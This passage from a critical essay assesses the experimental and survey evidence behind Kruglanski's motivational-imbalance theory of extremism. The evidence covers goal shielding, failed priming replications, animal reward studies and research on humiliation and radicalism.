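|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.46 |
| Being in shape | 29 of 30 | 22.21 |
| Doing well in school | 20 of 30 | 18.45 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0 of 30 | 21.46 |

A reminder of school made students more selective, and the activities they chose tended to be good for their studies as well as their health. A reminder of being in shape made no difference, since almost everything on the list was good for that too. Nothing on the list served the goal of drinking, and students reminded of alcohol chose nearly as many activities as the control group. According to Köpetz, the students reminded of alcohol gave up on serving both goals and inhibited the drinking goal. They recognised words about alcohol in 572 milliseconds after a health prime, compared with 552 after a neutral one. The other two groups did not slow down in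 this way.

So a competing goal seems to limit behaviour most when a person can partly satisfy both goals. When the two are completely at odds, the person may drop one, even without an unusually strong commitment to the other. For the extremism theory, this implies that a militant group could weaken a recruit's attachment to his family by convincing him that he could not have both his family and the cause. But Köpetz herself raises a problem with the comparison. Drinking is a narrower goal than doing well in school, and some students might see drinking as a means to getting drunk. They may have ignored the reminder of alcohol because drinking mattered less to them.

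### Passion and harmful means

The food experiments created a temporary imbalance in people who had no particular obsession with food, whereas research on passion studies commitments that people already have. In *When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder* (2013), Belanger, Lafreniere and colleagues, including Vallerand and Kruglanski, connected the suppression of alternative goals with Vallerand's distinction between obsessive and harmonious passion. On this view, a harmoniously passionate pianist can think about dinner with friends without feeling that it threatens her music, while an obsessive one has to put it out of her mind.

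A later paper looked at what the suppression does to a person's choice of means. Bélanger, Schumpe and Nisa (2019), in *How passionate individuals regulate their activity with other life domains*, compared multifinal means with counterfinal ones, which serve one goal and harm others. For the pianist, playing in a group with her friends would be multifinal, and practising through a wrist injury would be counterfinal. They ran four studies:

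- The first was a survey, which linked harmonious passion to a preference for multifinal means and obsessive passion to a preference for counterfinal ones.
- The second repeated this result and found that suppression of alternative goals mediated the link between obsessive passion and counterfinal means.
- The third manipulated passion experimentally, with similar results.
- The fourth manipulated the suppression itself and found that this changed how people evaluated the means.

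The fourth study matters most because it avoids the problem with the order of tasks in Köpetz's experiment. If researchers make people suppress their other goals, and those people then find harmful means more appealing, the suppression probably came first. The surveys are less informative because obsessive passion is by definition passion that conflicts with the rest of a person's life, so we would expect obsessive people to favour actions that harm the rest of their lives.

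A preference for counterfinal means would also explain why some people go further than they need to, which weakened constraints alone don't explain. The preference may come from the dilution effect. Köpetz's dissertation describes work by Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007), who found that the more goals an action serves, the less effective it seems for each one. By the same logic, an action that serves only the cause may seem especially effective, and one that requires great personal sacrifice may seem even more so, which may lead people to distrust an easy way of helping the cause just because it's easy.

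*The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession*, a 2021 review, extends these results to violent extremism. It argues that people obsessed with an ideology face constant conflict with family, education and work, and manage it through goal shielding. They then come to prefer counterfinal means, and few safeguards remain against self-defeating behaviour. The review says that other goals are "instantly minimized, suppressed and forgotten". This is a much stronger effect than the one in Köpetz's experiment, where students took 59 milliseconds longer to recognise words like "diet" but still recognised them, and half of the foods they chose were healthy.

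### Missing a cue while busy with something else

Cognitive psychologists have studied goal shielding separately, as part of attention control, asking how people concentrate without missing something important. In *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, Goschke and Dreisbach (2008) give the example of someone preparing a talk, who might miss the smell of fire by concentrating too hard but would never finish the talk if they kept checking for fires.

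In one experiment, 40 students in Dresden responded to arrows on a screen. Each arrow pointed left, right, up or down, and appeared to the left of, to the right of, above or below the centre. Half of the students pressed a key to show which way the arrow pointed and ignored its location. The other half did the reverse. All of them also had to press the space bar instead whenever a special cue appeared. In some blocks of trials, the cue was any arrow below the centre, and in others it was any arrow pointing down. Each student completed six blocks of 204 trials, with only six cues per block.

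Sometimes an arrow's direction matched its location, as when a downward arrow appeared at the bottom. At other times the two conflicted, and the student had to hold back the wrong response. Goschke and Dreisbach predicted that a conflict would make students shield their main task more strongly and so miss more cues. Students did miss more cues when there was a conflict, and the effect was large. Conflict accounted for 32% of the variation in missed cues that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

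Conflict trials are also harder, so the students might just have had less attention to spare. But conflict made a bigger difference when the cue depended on the feature that students were supposed to ignore. Students who were judging direction, for example, were especially likely to miss a cue that depended on location. Goschke and Dreisbach argue that difficulty alone should have impaired detection of both kinds of cue equally. This argument is good but not conclusive, because students missed fewer of the other cues to begin with, which left less room for conflict to make a difference. The interaction was also smaller than the main effect, accounting for 14% of the variation on the same kind of measure.

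The students hadn't forgotten the second instruction, however. They slowed down when an arrow resembled the cue, apparently to check whether it was the cue. So the second goal still influenced them, though apparently less, since they failed to act on it more often. This suggests that shielding an important need from other concerns would be incomplete too.

The experiment also does not show how shielding works. The students may have stopped looking for the cue, or they may have inhibited their memory of what to do when it appeared. These possibilities roughly match the selective attention and active inhibition that Kruglanski describes.

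The cue in this experiment had no personal importance to anyone, so it's a poor stand-in for hunger or fear. A threat is a better one because it bears directly on the need for safety. *Blind to threat* (2022) reports that a temporary goal can prevent people from attending to an imminent threat, even at an early stage of attention. If a goal adopted minutes earlier can interfere with noticing danger, it's at least plausible that a lifelong cause could too.

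### Whether the delays are really inhibition

Most of this research assumes that when an alternative goal is slower to come to mind, something has suppressed it, but the delay could have other causes, such as distraction. A hungry student who sees "eat" may start thinking about lunch and respond more slowly to whatever comes next. Köpetz adjusted for how quickly each student recognised neutral words, which accounts for students who are slow in general but not obviously for this kind of distraction.

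*Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) attributes the inhibition to retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. For example, someone who practises a few names from a class list may find the other names harder to remember. Similarly, alternative goals become less accessible because the person keeps bringing the focal goal to mind. This would also fit the finding that goals with the same purpose inhibit each other more, since closely related memories compete most. If this explanation is right, an extremist might think less about other goals because sermons, chants and videos keep reminding him of the cause, whether or not his need for significance is unusually strong. To compare the two explanations, researchers could vary how often people think about a goal separately from how much they want it.

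Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Whither Inhibition?*. They say that psychologists still don't agree on what inhibition is after a century of debate, and they propose treating it as an outcome people try to achieve rather than as a mental process. A dieter who wants to stop thinking about biscuits, for example, might distract herself or just not buy any. This objection doesn't dispute the experimental results, but it does affect what they explain. If inhibition is an outcome, saying that a militant ignores his family because he has inhibited his concern for them only restates what needs explaining, and the theory would still have to describe how he did it.

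### Goal priming after the failed replications

Many of these experiments also rely on priming. Psychologists had reported that subtle cues could change what people did long after they saw them. In one famous study, reading words about old age made people walk more slowly as they left the laboratory. But over the past fifteen years, other researchers have repeated priming experiments and often found no effect. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013) reported two failures for primes that were supposed to make people perform better. *Many Labs 5* describes an experiment with 98 people in which priming goals of action or inaction affected how much they responded on later tasks. Sonnleitner and Voracek repeated it with 105 people in 2015 and did not find the predicted effects.

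The original effects were perhaps suspiciously large. *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012), which reports a failed replication, collected well-known results and found that effects of 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations were typical. The effect of the words about old age was 1.06 standard deviations. Subtle cues would have to be remarkably powerful to produce effects this large. A more likely explanation is that small studies give erratic results and journals tend to publish the impressive ones. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) found both problems in studies of goal priming outside the laboratory.

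The verdict on the most famous case, priming with words about old age, has become harsher since then. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an openly polemical post, counts 12 such studies by 2012 and calculates that, given their results, a new study could have found anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large one. It adds that large preregistered studies have since failed to find the effect and that priming theorists have largely abandoned the research. It also criticises the habit of publishing failed replications as discoveries of moderators, which are conditions that change an effect's strength. The 2002 studies of goal shielding report several moderators. That alone doesn't make the studies suspect, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat each of them.

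How much these failures affect the evidence for goal shielding depends on what the prime is used to change. Researchers have repeatedly confirmed that a prime can change how quickly people recognise a related word a moment later, and the reaction-time measure of goal shielding resembles this kind of priming. But related words usually speed each other up, while goal shielding predicts a slowdown, so the standard finding doesn't by itself support it. Köpetz used words about eating to change which foods students wanted, which relies on the less dependable kind of priming, in which cues change motives and choices.

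Her results also resemble the ones that failed to replicate because the samples were small and the effects large. If the eating words truly changed the number of foods by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with 43 students would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, she would have needed about 200 students. In the experiment on healthy activities, students chose about 1.8 standard deviations fewer activities after words about school were flashed for 40 milliseconds than after words about being in shape. That is roughly as large as the average difference in height between men and women. It's hard to believe that words nobody consciously saw had such a large effect on what students said about their own habits.

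Other parts of the evidence don't have this weakness. One version of the food experiment used mental contrasting, a deliberate exercise, instead of hidden words. Goschke and Dreisbach used no word primes at all. *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, by Veling and van Knippenberg, found that forming an intention made people inhibit distracting stimuli. A dissertation from Jena, *On the temporal dynamics of implicit self-regulation*, measured how people's automatic evaluations of two goals changed once the researcher introduced the second as an alternative. It compared each person's evaluations with their own earlier ones and found a form of shielding, which therefore can't be explained by some people having liked one goal less all along.

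These findings are related to the original experiments, but no direct replication of the 2002 studies or the food experiments seems to have appeared, which is surprising given how much the extremism theory relies on them. The general claim that pursuing one goal reduces attention to others is probably sound, because several groups have supported it with different methods. The claim that commitment to one goal makes people accept harmful means has much less independent support, since it rests mainly on work by Kruglanski and his former students and collaborators. A large preregistered version of the mental contrasting experiment would be a cheap way to test it.

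### From seconds to years

Even if all these results held up, the experiments measured delays that arose within seconds, whereas a person can belong to a militant group for years. Kruglanski argues that a narrative and a network prolong the imbalance by keeping the cause accessible, or easily brought to mind. Someone surrounded by comrades, slogans and pictures of martyrs is constantly reminded of it. On this view, shielding doesn't have to last for years, because these cues trigger it again many times a day.

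This answer assumes only that people think more about a subject when others keep talking about it, which is uncontroversial. It does not depend on the priming effects that failed to replicate, since a daily sermon is a far stronger reminder than a word that flashes for 40 milliseconds. If the reminders maintain the shielding, a militant who spends a month away from his group should start to think about his family and his safety again. Researchers could test this by measuring how accessible these concerns are to committed activists before and after such a break, but none of the experiments described here did so.

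The research on passion helps somewhat, since people may have had their passions for years before the study. But it measures the strength of an existing commitment and doesn't follow people while the commitment forms. *GOALIATH*, a 2021 theory of goal-directed behaviour, says there is massive evidence that people who report more commitment to a goal perform better, especially on difficult tasks. It also says psychologists still can't explain how commitment works or how it turns a goal that someone merely has into one they pursue. Without that explanation, it's hard to say whether a ten-year commitment is a longer version of what happens in the laboratory or something different.

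People also have slower ways of neglecting a goal. A militant might decide to put off having a family until the struggle is over, aware of what he is giving up. He might move away from his parents to avoid seeing them worry. Both would look like shielding to an observer, but neither requires him to suppress a thought automatically. They would also leave more of the original concern intact, which might make it easier to return to ordinary life.

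The food experiments are also limited as a model of extremism. The students in Köpetz's study were already watching their weight, which for many of them was probably a long-standing commitment. A few minutes of words about food made them want pizza, so a passing desire overrode a lasting goal. An extremist does the opposite when he goes hungry or risks his life for a cause he adopted years ago. The theory holds that the same process works in both directions, which may be true, but the experiment tested only the easier direction.

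## Animal experiments on one reward displacing others

Animal experiments can produce much stronger imbalances than experiments on students, because researchers can starve animals for days or give them unlimited cocaine. Kruglanski cites studies of flies, mice and other animals as evidence that one need suppresses others in many species. The researchers who ran those studies wanted to know how hunger changes taste, how the brain controls fighting and how rats learn what to eat. Because they weren't testing his theory, they had no reason to design experiments that would confirm it, but they also didn't measure exactly what it predicts.

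### Hungry flies and bitter food

In *Independent, Reciprocal Neuromodulatory Control of Sweet and Bitter Taste Sensitivity during Starvation* (2014), Inagaki, Panse and Anderson studied how starvation changes what fruit flies will accept. They held each fly in a pipette tip and touched a drop of liquid to its mouthparts. A fly that accepts the drop extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

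*Neuronal Mechanism of State Control in Drosophila Melanogaster* (Inagaki, 2014), a thesis containing an earlier version of the work, reports that after two days without food, half of the flies responded to a sugar solution about 4.6 times weaker than the one needed to get a response from half of the fed flies. The starved flies also tolerated about ten times as much lobeline, a bitter substance, before refusing a sugary drop.

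The starved flies could have tolerated more lobeline partly because sugar tasted better to them and masked the bitterness. Inagaki therefore gave them weaker sugar than the fed flies, so that 50% to 60% of each group would accept a drop without lobeline. The starved flies still tolerated 4.8 times as much lobeline as the fed ones.

Kruglanski interprets this to mean that the flies' "concern" for taste declines as their concern for nutrition grows. Their behaviour fits this description, but the mechanism is not much like one concern crowding out another. When Inagaki fed well-nourished flies a chemical that raises dopamine, they became more sensitive to sugar, as if they were hungry, but no less sensitive to bitterness. When a different chemical signal was weakened, starved flies kept more of their sensitivity to bitterness and responded normally to sugar. A stronger appetite for sugar therefore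 doesn't by itself reduce the aversion to bitterness. Kruglanski could correctly reply that the dominant need is hunger, which causes both changes, rather than the appetite for sugar. But this makes the fly a weaker parallel to goal shielding, in which the active goal itself inhibits its competitors.

Most of the increase in sensitivity to sugar came in the first six hours, while the tolerance for bitterness appeared only after a full day. Inagaki suggests that this order reflects risk, since accepting weaker sugar is fairly safe, but bitter food may be poisonous and is worth eating only when the alternative is starvation. Even starved flies refused the drop if it contained enough lobeline. This looks like a strong preference rather than complete shielding, because the danger of poison still affected their choice.

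The evidence from the taste neurons is mixed. Inagaki found that bitter-sensing neurons responded less to a low dose of lobeline in starved flies, but the difference at a higher dose wasn't statistically significant. A 2019 study, *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila*, compared fed flies with flies starved for two days and found no difference in how these neurons responded to lobeline. The fed flies avoided the taste of acetic acid, though, while the starved flies were attracted to it. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, a review, concludes that hunger probably also acts at later stages of taste processing. So the change in behaviour seems well supported, but Kruglanski's statement that the taste neurons become less sensitive to bitterness is less certain.

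### Male mice with rivals and mates

The mouse study comes closer to showing active inhibition. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues recorded from 104 neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in five male mice. Each mouse met males, which it tended to attack, and females, which it tended to mate with. Forty-three of the neurons fired more when a male was present. Of these, 25 responded to both sexes, mostly early in the encounter. The other 18 fired more only with males, and 14 of them fell below their resting rate when the mouse was with a female.

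Lin and colleagues then used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Before mating, the light made males attack the female in over 80% of trials. During copulation, the same light often had no effect. Four times as much light provoked an attack in five of seven males, but only after a longer delay. After ejaculation, the original amount of light triggered attacks as often as it had before mating.

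This is good evidence that one activity can temporarily suppress the motivation for another, and that a strong enough stimulus can overcome the suppression. Kruglanski goes further, saying that when mating becomes the main concern, needs such as defence against aggressors are inhibited. Lin and colleagues didn't test this. The light made males attack the female they were mating with, not a rival who had attacked them, and the researchers say the relationship between these neurons and defensive aggression has yet to be studied. A male that doesn't attack his mate isn't sacrificing one need for another, since attacking her would interfere with mating.

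The suppression was also lopsided. Only 2 of the 10 neurons that responded solely to females fired below their resting rate when the mouse met a male. If a dominant concern generally suppresses its competitors, fighting should suppress mating about as much as mating suppresses fighting, but ten neurons are too few to be conclusive.

Later research complicates the idea of two competing drives. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes an experiment on one type of neuron in the same region. Weak stimulation made mice mount, stronger stimulation produced a mixture of mounting and attack, and the strongest produced only attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, describe another region, further upstream, that controls both behaviours. The choice between them may therefore happen partly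 before signals reach the neurons Lin and colleagues recorded.

### Whether animals prefer balance

Kruglanski also argues that animals prefer to satisfy several needs at once. He cites *Starch-based conditioned flavor preferences in rats* (Elizalde and Sclafani, 1988). As he describes it, a hungry and thirsty animal can drink from two bottles of water, one of which contains a tasteless source of calories. After trying both, it comes to prefer the bottle with calories, which is a multifinal means because it relieves both hunger and thirst.

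Rats very much like the taste of Polycose, the starch used in this research, so researchers have to separate the effect of its taste from what happens after the rat swallows. One way is to put the starch directly into the stomach. In *Robust conditioned flavor preference produced by intragastric starch infusions in rats* (1988), rats drank cherry-flavoured or grape-flavoured water while a tube delivered starch with one flavour and plain water with the other. After four days of training, they took 96% of their fluid from the flavour that had come with starch. The preference lasted through four more days in which both flavours came with plain water.

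These rats had as much ordinary food as they wanted. Sclafani (2016) concludes in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* that relieving hunger may contribute to such preferences but isn't essential. He also reports that hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose that gave them no energy, but not a flavour paired with fructose, which did give them energy. The gut apparently detects glucose in particular, so an animal that prefers the caloric bottle isn't necessarily trying to meet two needs.

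Animals sometimes choose the less balanced option, too. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that rats on restricted food came to prefer saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, to a glucose solution. They kept this preference as the researchers raised the glucose concentration from 4% to 8%. Because these hungry rats chose sweetness over calories, the result is poor evidence for a general preference for balance.

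### Making one reward artificially strong

An animal that neglects other things for food or mating usually does so briefly. Other experimenters have given animals a reward far stronger than any they would normally encounter. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. Olds reported in *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958) that some rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 24 hours.

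Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested whether brain stimulation could displace food. Their rats could get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever. When the researchers added a second lever, available during the same hour, that stimulated the hypothalamus, rats spent so much of that time pressing it that they starved. This is probably the clearest case in any animal of one reward displacing a survival need.

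The single-hour limit affected this result, however. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) made both stimulation and food available around the clock for weeks. Their rats pressed the lever a great deal but still stopped to eat and sleep. Stimulation was probably about as attractive in both experiments, but with food always available, a rat could put off eating without missing its only chance.

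Kruglanski and his colleagues cite Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's work on addiction. In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), Robinson and Berridge distinguished "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives. "Wanting" is how strongly the reward and reminders of it attract attention and drive behaviour, which may differ from what a person consciously wishes for. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and reminders of it, so that "wanting" grows even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

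Berridge and Robinson found support for the distinction in rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine. The rats wouldn't eat unless someone fed them, but they still made the facial movements that rats make when they taste something they like when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. So a rat can like sugar without "wanting" it, and an addict may "want" a drug that they don't like.

A later experiment looks even more like motivational imbalance. In *Optogenetic excitation of central amygdala amplifies and narrows incentive motivation to pursue one reward above another* (2014), Mike Robinson, Warlow and Berridge let rats choose between two levers that delivered identical sugar pellets. One lever's pellet came with a pulse of light that activated neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. The rats came to pursue that pellet almost exclusively. They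 wouldn't work for the light alone, so the stimulation seems to have made the pellet more attractive rather than acting as a separate reward. In 2020, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge used a similar method to make rats keep returning to a rod that gave them electric shocks.

These results support the claim that a brain process can focus motivation on one object and override an aversion to pain. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that the dominant motive comes from a basic need, because nobody has a basic need for cocaine, or for one of two identical pellets rather than the other. Kruglanski describes an addict's need for a drug as "acquired", which allows the theory to cover addiction but weakens the meaning of "need". Excessive "wanting" also doesn't require shielding, since the drug could attract an addict more strongly while his concern for his health stays the same.

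### Drug choice when something else is available

In many classic drug experiments, a rat lived alone in a bare cage with a lever that delivered the drug. Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Ninety percent of the rats on cocaine died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. The cocaine rats had food but neglected themselves badly, so the drug may have suppressed every other concern.

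In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose on each trial between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that delivered a drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Of the rats, 94% preferred the sweet water. Raising the dose of cocaine didn't reverse the preference. Even rats whose cocaine use had escalated, a sign of addiction, mostly chose saccharin.

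The preference for sweetness may partly reflect timing, because the sweetness is immediate, while an injection takes at least a few seconds to affect the brain, and animals generally favour quicker rewards. The experiment does show that most rats with a history of heavy cocaine use could still respond to another reward as soon as they could get one, though it doesn't show that cocaine is harmless to rats with something sweet to drink.

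In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that rats also overwhelmingly chose company over drugs. They trained the rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a short time with another rat. The preference for company held for both sexes, at different drug doses, and even for rats that scored high on a measure of addiction based on the criteria for diagnosing people. When the researchers delayed the company or paired it with an electric shock, more rats went back to the drug.

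Lenoir and colleagues wanted to compare sweetness with cocaine, and Venniro and colleagues wanted a more realistic model of addiction. Neither group was testing Kruglanski's theory, but their results bear on it because they suggest another explanation for single-minded behaviour. A rat that presses a lever for cocaine all day may have lost interest in everything else, or it may have nothing else worth doing. An observer can't tell which until the rat has an alternative. For most of these rats, the lack of an alternative seems to be the right explanation.

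The theory can partly accommodate this. It already allows for a competing need to fade when a person stops expecting to satisfy it, so a lonely rat's need for company might have faded until another rat became available. But even rats with a long history of drug use preferred company, which suggests that the need had never faded much. The 6% of rats that didn't prefer saccharin to cocaine may be the better parallel to extremists, who are also a small minority. It would be useful to know whether those rats also cared less about food, warmth or safety in situations that had nothing to do with cocaine.

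### From a hungry fly to a lasting commitment

It isn't surprising that all of these animals gave priority to one thing over another, because an animal can't fight, mate, eat and flee all at once, and any nervous system needs some way of choosing. Different species could have evolved different ways to do this. In the fly, hormones released during starvation alter the response to bitterness, while in the student experiments, one goal made thoughts about another slower to come to mind. Calling both motivational imbalance describes what they have in common, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism produces them.

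The fly's change of priorities also helps it survive, because a starving fly that refuses bitter food to avoid poison will soon die anyway. Something similar may be true of starving people. But a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of something his body doesn't need, so an experiment in which hunger overrides taste can't explain how he comes to put a political cause ahead of eating.

Animal and human imbalances also differ in how long they last. Kruglanski claims that shared beliefs and groups make human imbalances last, but experiments on flies and mice can't test this because these animals have no ideologies. Addiction complicates his claim. Robinson and Berridge hold that the increased "wanting" can persist for months or years after drug use stops, and researchers have produced lasting sensitisation in rats. If so, one kind of imbalance can last without shared beliefs or a group.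 A militant's commitment might depend on a similar change in the brain, on his comrades, or on both, and we can't tell which from the animal experiments.

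## Surveys and experiments on loss of significance

The theory's main claim about violence is that people turn to it because they want to matter. Animal experiments can't test this claim, but psychologists have tested it by asking people, including imprisoned militants, how humiliated they feel and how extreme their views are. They have also had ordinary people recall a humiliation and then immediately answer questions about their views.

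*Significance-Quest Theory* lists rejection, exclusion, humiliation and failure as ways of losing significance, and distinguishes significance from self-esteem. For example, a suffragette in the 1920s might have thought well of herself even though society gave her little respect. Kruglanski and his co-authors think that low social worth, more than low self-esteem, drives people like her into protest movements. A self-esteem questionnaire could therefore miss this motive.

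### Militants in prison and Americans recalling humiliation

In *The road to extremism*, Webber, Babush and colleagues (2018) proposed that humiliation leads to extremism by making people uncertain about themselves. A man whose neighbours shame him can no longer be sure he is as respectable as he thought. This uncertainty raises his need for cognitive closure, the wish for a definite answer. An extreme ideology then appeals to him because it offers a clear-cut way to win back respect.

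Researchers first surveyed Islamist militants imprisoned in the Philippines and Tamil separatists imprisoned in Sri Lanka. According to Moskalenko and Kruglanski, the researchers asked about experiences such as humiliation and marginalisation, and measured need for closure and how extreme the prisoners' political attitudes were. Prisoners who reported more loss of significance had a higher need for closure, and both were associated with more extreme attitudes.

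All of these prisoners had a history of extremism. The surveys therefore compare more extreme militants with less extreme ones, and can't show how either differed from neighbours who never joined. Prison is itself humiliating, and the Tamil separatists had also lost a long war, so some of the humiliation may have come after they took up arms.

The two experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who would think about a loss. Some American adults recalled a time they were humiliated, then answered questions about their need for closure and their politics. They expressed more extreme beliefs than participants who hadn't recalled a humiliation. Moderate beliefs did not increase, which suggests the exercise didn't just make people agree more strongly with everything.

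Moskalenko and Kruglanski conclude that loss of significance causes extremism. The experiments support this when extremism is measured by a questionnaire shortly after people recall an unpleasant memory. They don't show that the effect lasts until the next day, or that anyone would act on their answers.

The explanation also differs from goal shielding. On Webber and colleagues' account, a humiliated person chooses an extreme ideology because it is clear, and he could do so while caring about his safety and family as much as ever. The two processes may be connected, since the 2002 studies of goal shielding found that need for closure affected how strongly people inhibited other goals. But measuring need for closure doesn't show whether the prisoners or the Americans had inhibited any other goals.

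*The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* (Dugas, Bélanger and colleagues, 2016) reported six studies of people's willingness to make sacrifices for a cause. People who felt they had lost significance were more willing, and experiments in two contexts showed that experiences of low self-worth increased willingness. In one experiment, the effect remained after the researchers controlled for positive and negative mood. The control matters because recalling a failure makes most people feel bad, which may make them readier to do something drastic. In another experiment, failing at something important increased willingness more than failing at something trivial.

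The last study found that self-sacrifice increased people's sense of significance more than pleasurable experiences did. Dugas and colleagues take this as evidence that sacrifice can restore lost significance. The result might also reflect effort justification, the tendency to value something more because one has given up a lot for it, which Moskalenko and Kruglanski themselves describe. People who have made a sacrifice have a reason to believe that it was meaningful. Pleasure is also a weak comparison, because the theory has to explain why someone would choose sacrifice over a promotion or a sporting victory, which can also make a person feel important.

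### What a mediation analysis can't show

Webber and colleagues' claim about need for closure is about mediation, as is Köpetz's claim that students accepted fattening food because they had inhibited the goal of dieting. In a survey, the analysis starts from correlations between answers people gave at the same time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that loss of significance correlates at 0.4 with need for closure, and need for closure correlates at 0.5 with extreme views. If loss affects extremism only by way of need for closure, then in a simple linear model loss and extremism should correlate at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

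Other explanations predict the same three correlations. A militant's extreme views might make him impatient with doubt, and his impatience might lead him to remember old slights as humiliations. Reversing the order gives 0.5 × 0.4, which is still 0.2. Or some people may have had a high need for closure since childhood, which makes them both quick to feel humiliated and fond of simple ideologies. That would also predict 0.2. Even a survey of a million people couldn't distinguish between these explanations without further information, such as which change came first.

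The experiments with Americans solve part of the problem, because the researchers controlled who recalled a humiliation. But they only measured need for closure. Humiliation might increase need for closure and extreme views separately, for instance by making people angry. To show that need for closure matters, researchers would have to raise or lower it directly, as Bélanger, Schumpe and Nisa did with the suppression of other goals in their fourth study of passion.

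### Five years of harassment and radical acts

Miklikowska, Jasko and Kudrnac (2022), in *The Making of a Radical*, analysed yearly surveys of 892 Swedish adolescents from about age 13 to 17. The repeated surveys help establish the order of events. Each year, the adolescents reported whether classmates harassed or bullied them, and how often in the past year they had done five things, such as painting political graffiti, joining an illegal demonstration or breaking the law on political grounds. Asking about past actions is better than asking about attitudes, though it still relies on teenagers telling the truth.

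Adolescents who reported more harassment overall also reported more radical acts, with one standard deviation more harassment corresponding to 0.23 standard deviations more radical acts. They also tended to report slightly more radical acts in years when they reported more harassment than was usual for them. But more harassment in one year didn't predict more radical acts a year later, and radical acts didn't predict later harassment.

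Humiliation may have a quick effect that wears off within a year, which would fit Kruglanski's view that most imbalances end on their own. Or something else, such as a family crisis or a new group of friends, may have caused both the harassment and the radical acts. Yearly surveys are too far apart to tell. Radicalism declined faster among harassed adolescents, perhaps because they started at a higher level. The researchers had expected it to decline more slowly. Most of the adolescents committed few radical acts at any age, and the average score fell from 1.11 to 1.04 on a scale where 1 meant never.

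Other results fit the theory better. Being in a class with a lot of harassment made no clear difference to radical acts, so the adolescents probably weren't just copying aggressive classmates. Harassment was also less strongly associated with radical acts among those who found their teachers supportive, as we'd expect if respect from teachers can partly make up for contempt from classmates. The association was stronger in years when adolescents felt more rejected by their parents.

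### Ambition and appearance

If the quest for significance drives extremism in general, losing significance should matter outside politics too. The first study in *Ambition and extreme behavior* surveyed 299 American adults about their ambition and about how much it bothers them when others get what they themselves deserve. The participants then named a cause they cared about and said how willing they were to sacrifice their money, their relationships with relatives or themselves for it. Willingness to sacrifice correlated at 0.18 with ambition and at 0.09 with sensitivity to such unfair treatment, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Ambition predicted willingness to sacrifice more strongly among people who were more sensitive.

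The second study was an experiment with 193 Italians. One group recalled three occasions when others had enjoyed better opportunities or got what the participant deserved, while the control group described their last meal, a restaurant and a typical day. The first group rated their treatment in the situations they recalled as far more unjust (7.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.6), but the exercise had no overall effect on willingness to sacrifice. Ambition again predicted sacrifice more strongly in the group that had recalled unfairness (p = .036).

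This is awkward for the claim that losing significance generally makes people more extreme. If recalling unfairness made ambitious participants more willing to make sacrifices but had no effect on average, it must have made the least ambitious less willing. A defender of the theory could say that unambitious people respond to unfairness by giving up on recognition, but the researchers didn't predict this. The experiment's measure of extremism was also rather mild. Participants named a goal dear to them and said, for instance, whether they would pursue it even if their loved ones rejected them. A woman whose parents disapprove of her becoming a musician could strongly agree without being an extremist in any ordinary sense.

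*Significance loss brings to extreme self-care related behaviors* surveyed 401 Italian adults, mostly women, recruited through links on social media. Those who felt more humiliated or disrespected reported more extreme self-care, such as spending more than they should on their appearance (a correlation of 0.21). The researchers proposed that loss of significance makes people more open to others' opinions, that this openness makes their passion for self-care more obsessive than harmonious, and that this obsessive passion leads to extreme self-care.

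The effect along this whole chain was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.004 out of a total effect of 0.20. The largest part, 0.09, went through openness to others' opinions alone, but the questions about others' opinions overlap with those about extreme self-care. One item about others' opinions was about whether it was important that others liked the participant's appearance, and one item about extreme self-care was about whether the idea of leaving the house without attending to it disturbed her. People who agree with one will probably agree with the other, however significant they feel. Harmonious passion also correlated at 0.55 with extreme self-care, which is strange if extreme self-care is supposed to come from imbalance.

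The researchers also tested a reversed model, in which extreme self-care leads to feelings of lost significance, and rejected it because its indirect effects were not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the total indirect effect was −0.001 to 0.18 in the reversed model and 0.05 to 0.21 in the original. Those results are too similar to settle whether the feelings of lost significance or the extreme self-care came first, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect.

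### Obsessive passion and unmet needs

Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues (2017), in *Obsessive Passion*, studied the other side of imbalance, namely how well Deci and Ryan's three needs were met outside a favourite activity. Their four studies, with 648 people in all, covered amateur musicians, people with various hobbies, young basketball players and government professionals in Quebec. In each study, people whose needs were less satisfied outside the activity were more obsessive about it, after controlling for satisfaction within it. Harmonious passion did not follow this pattern.

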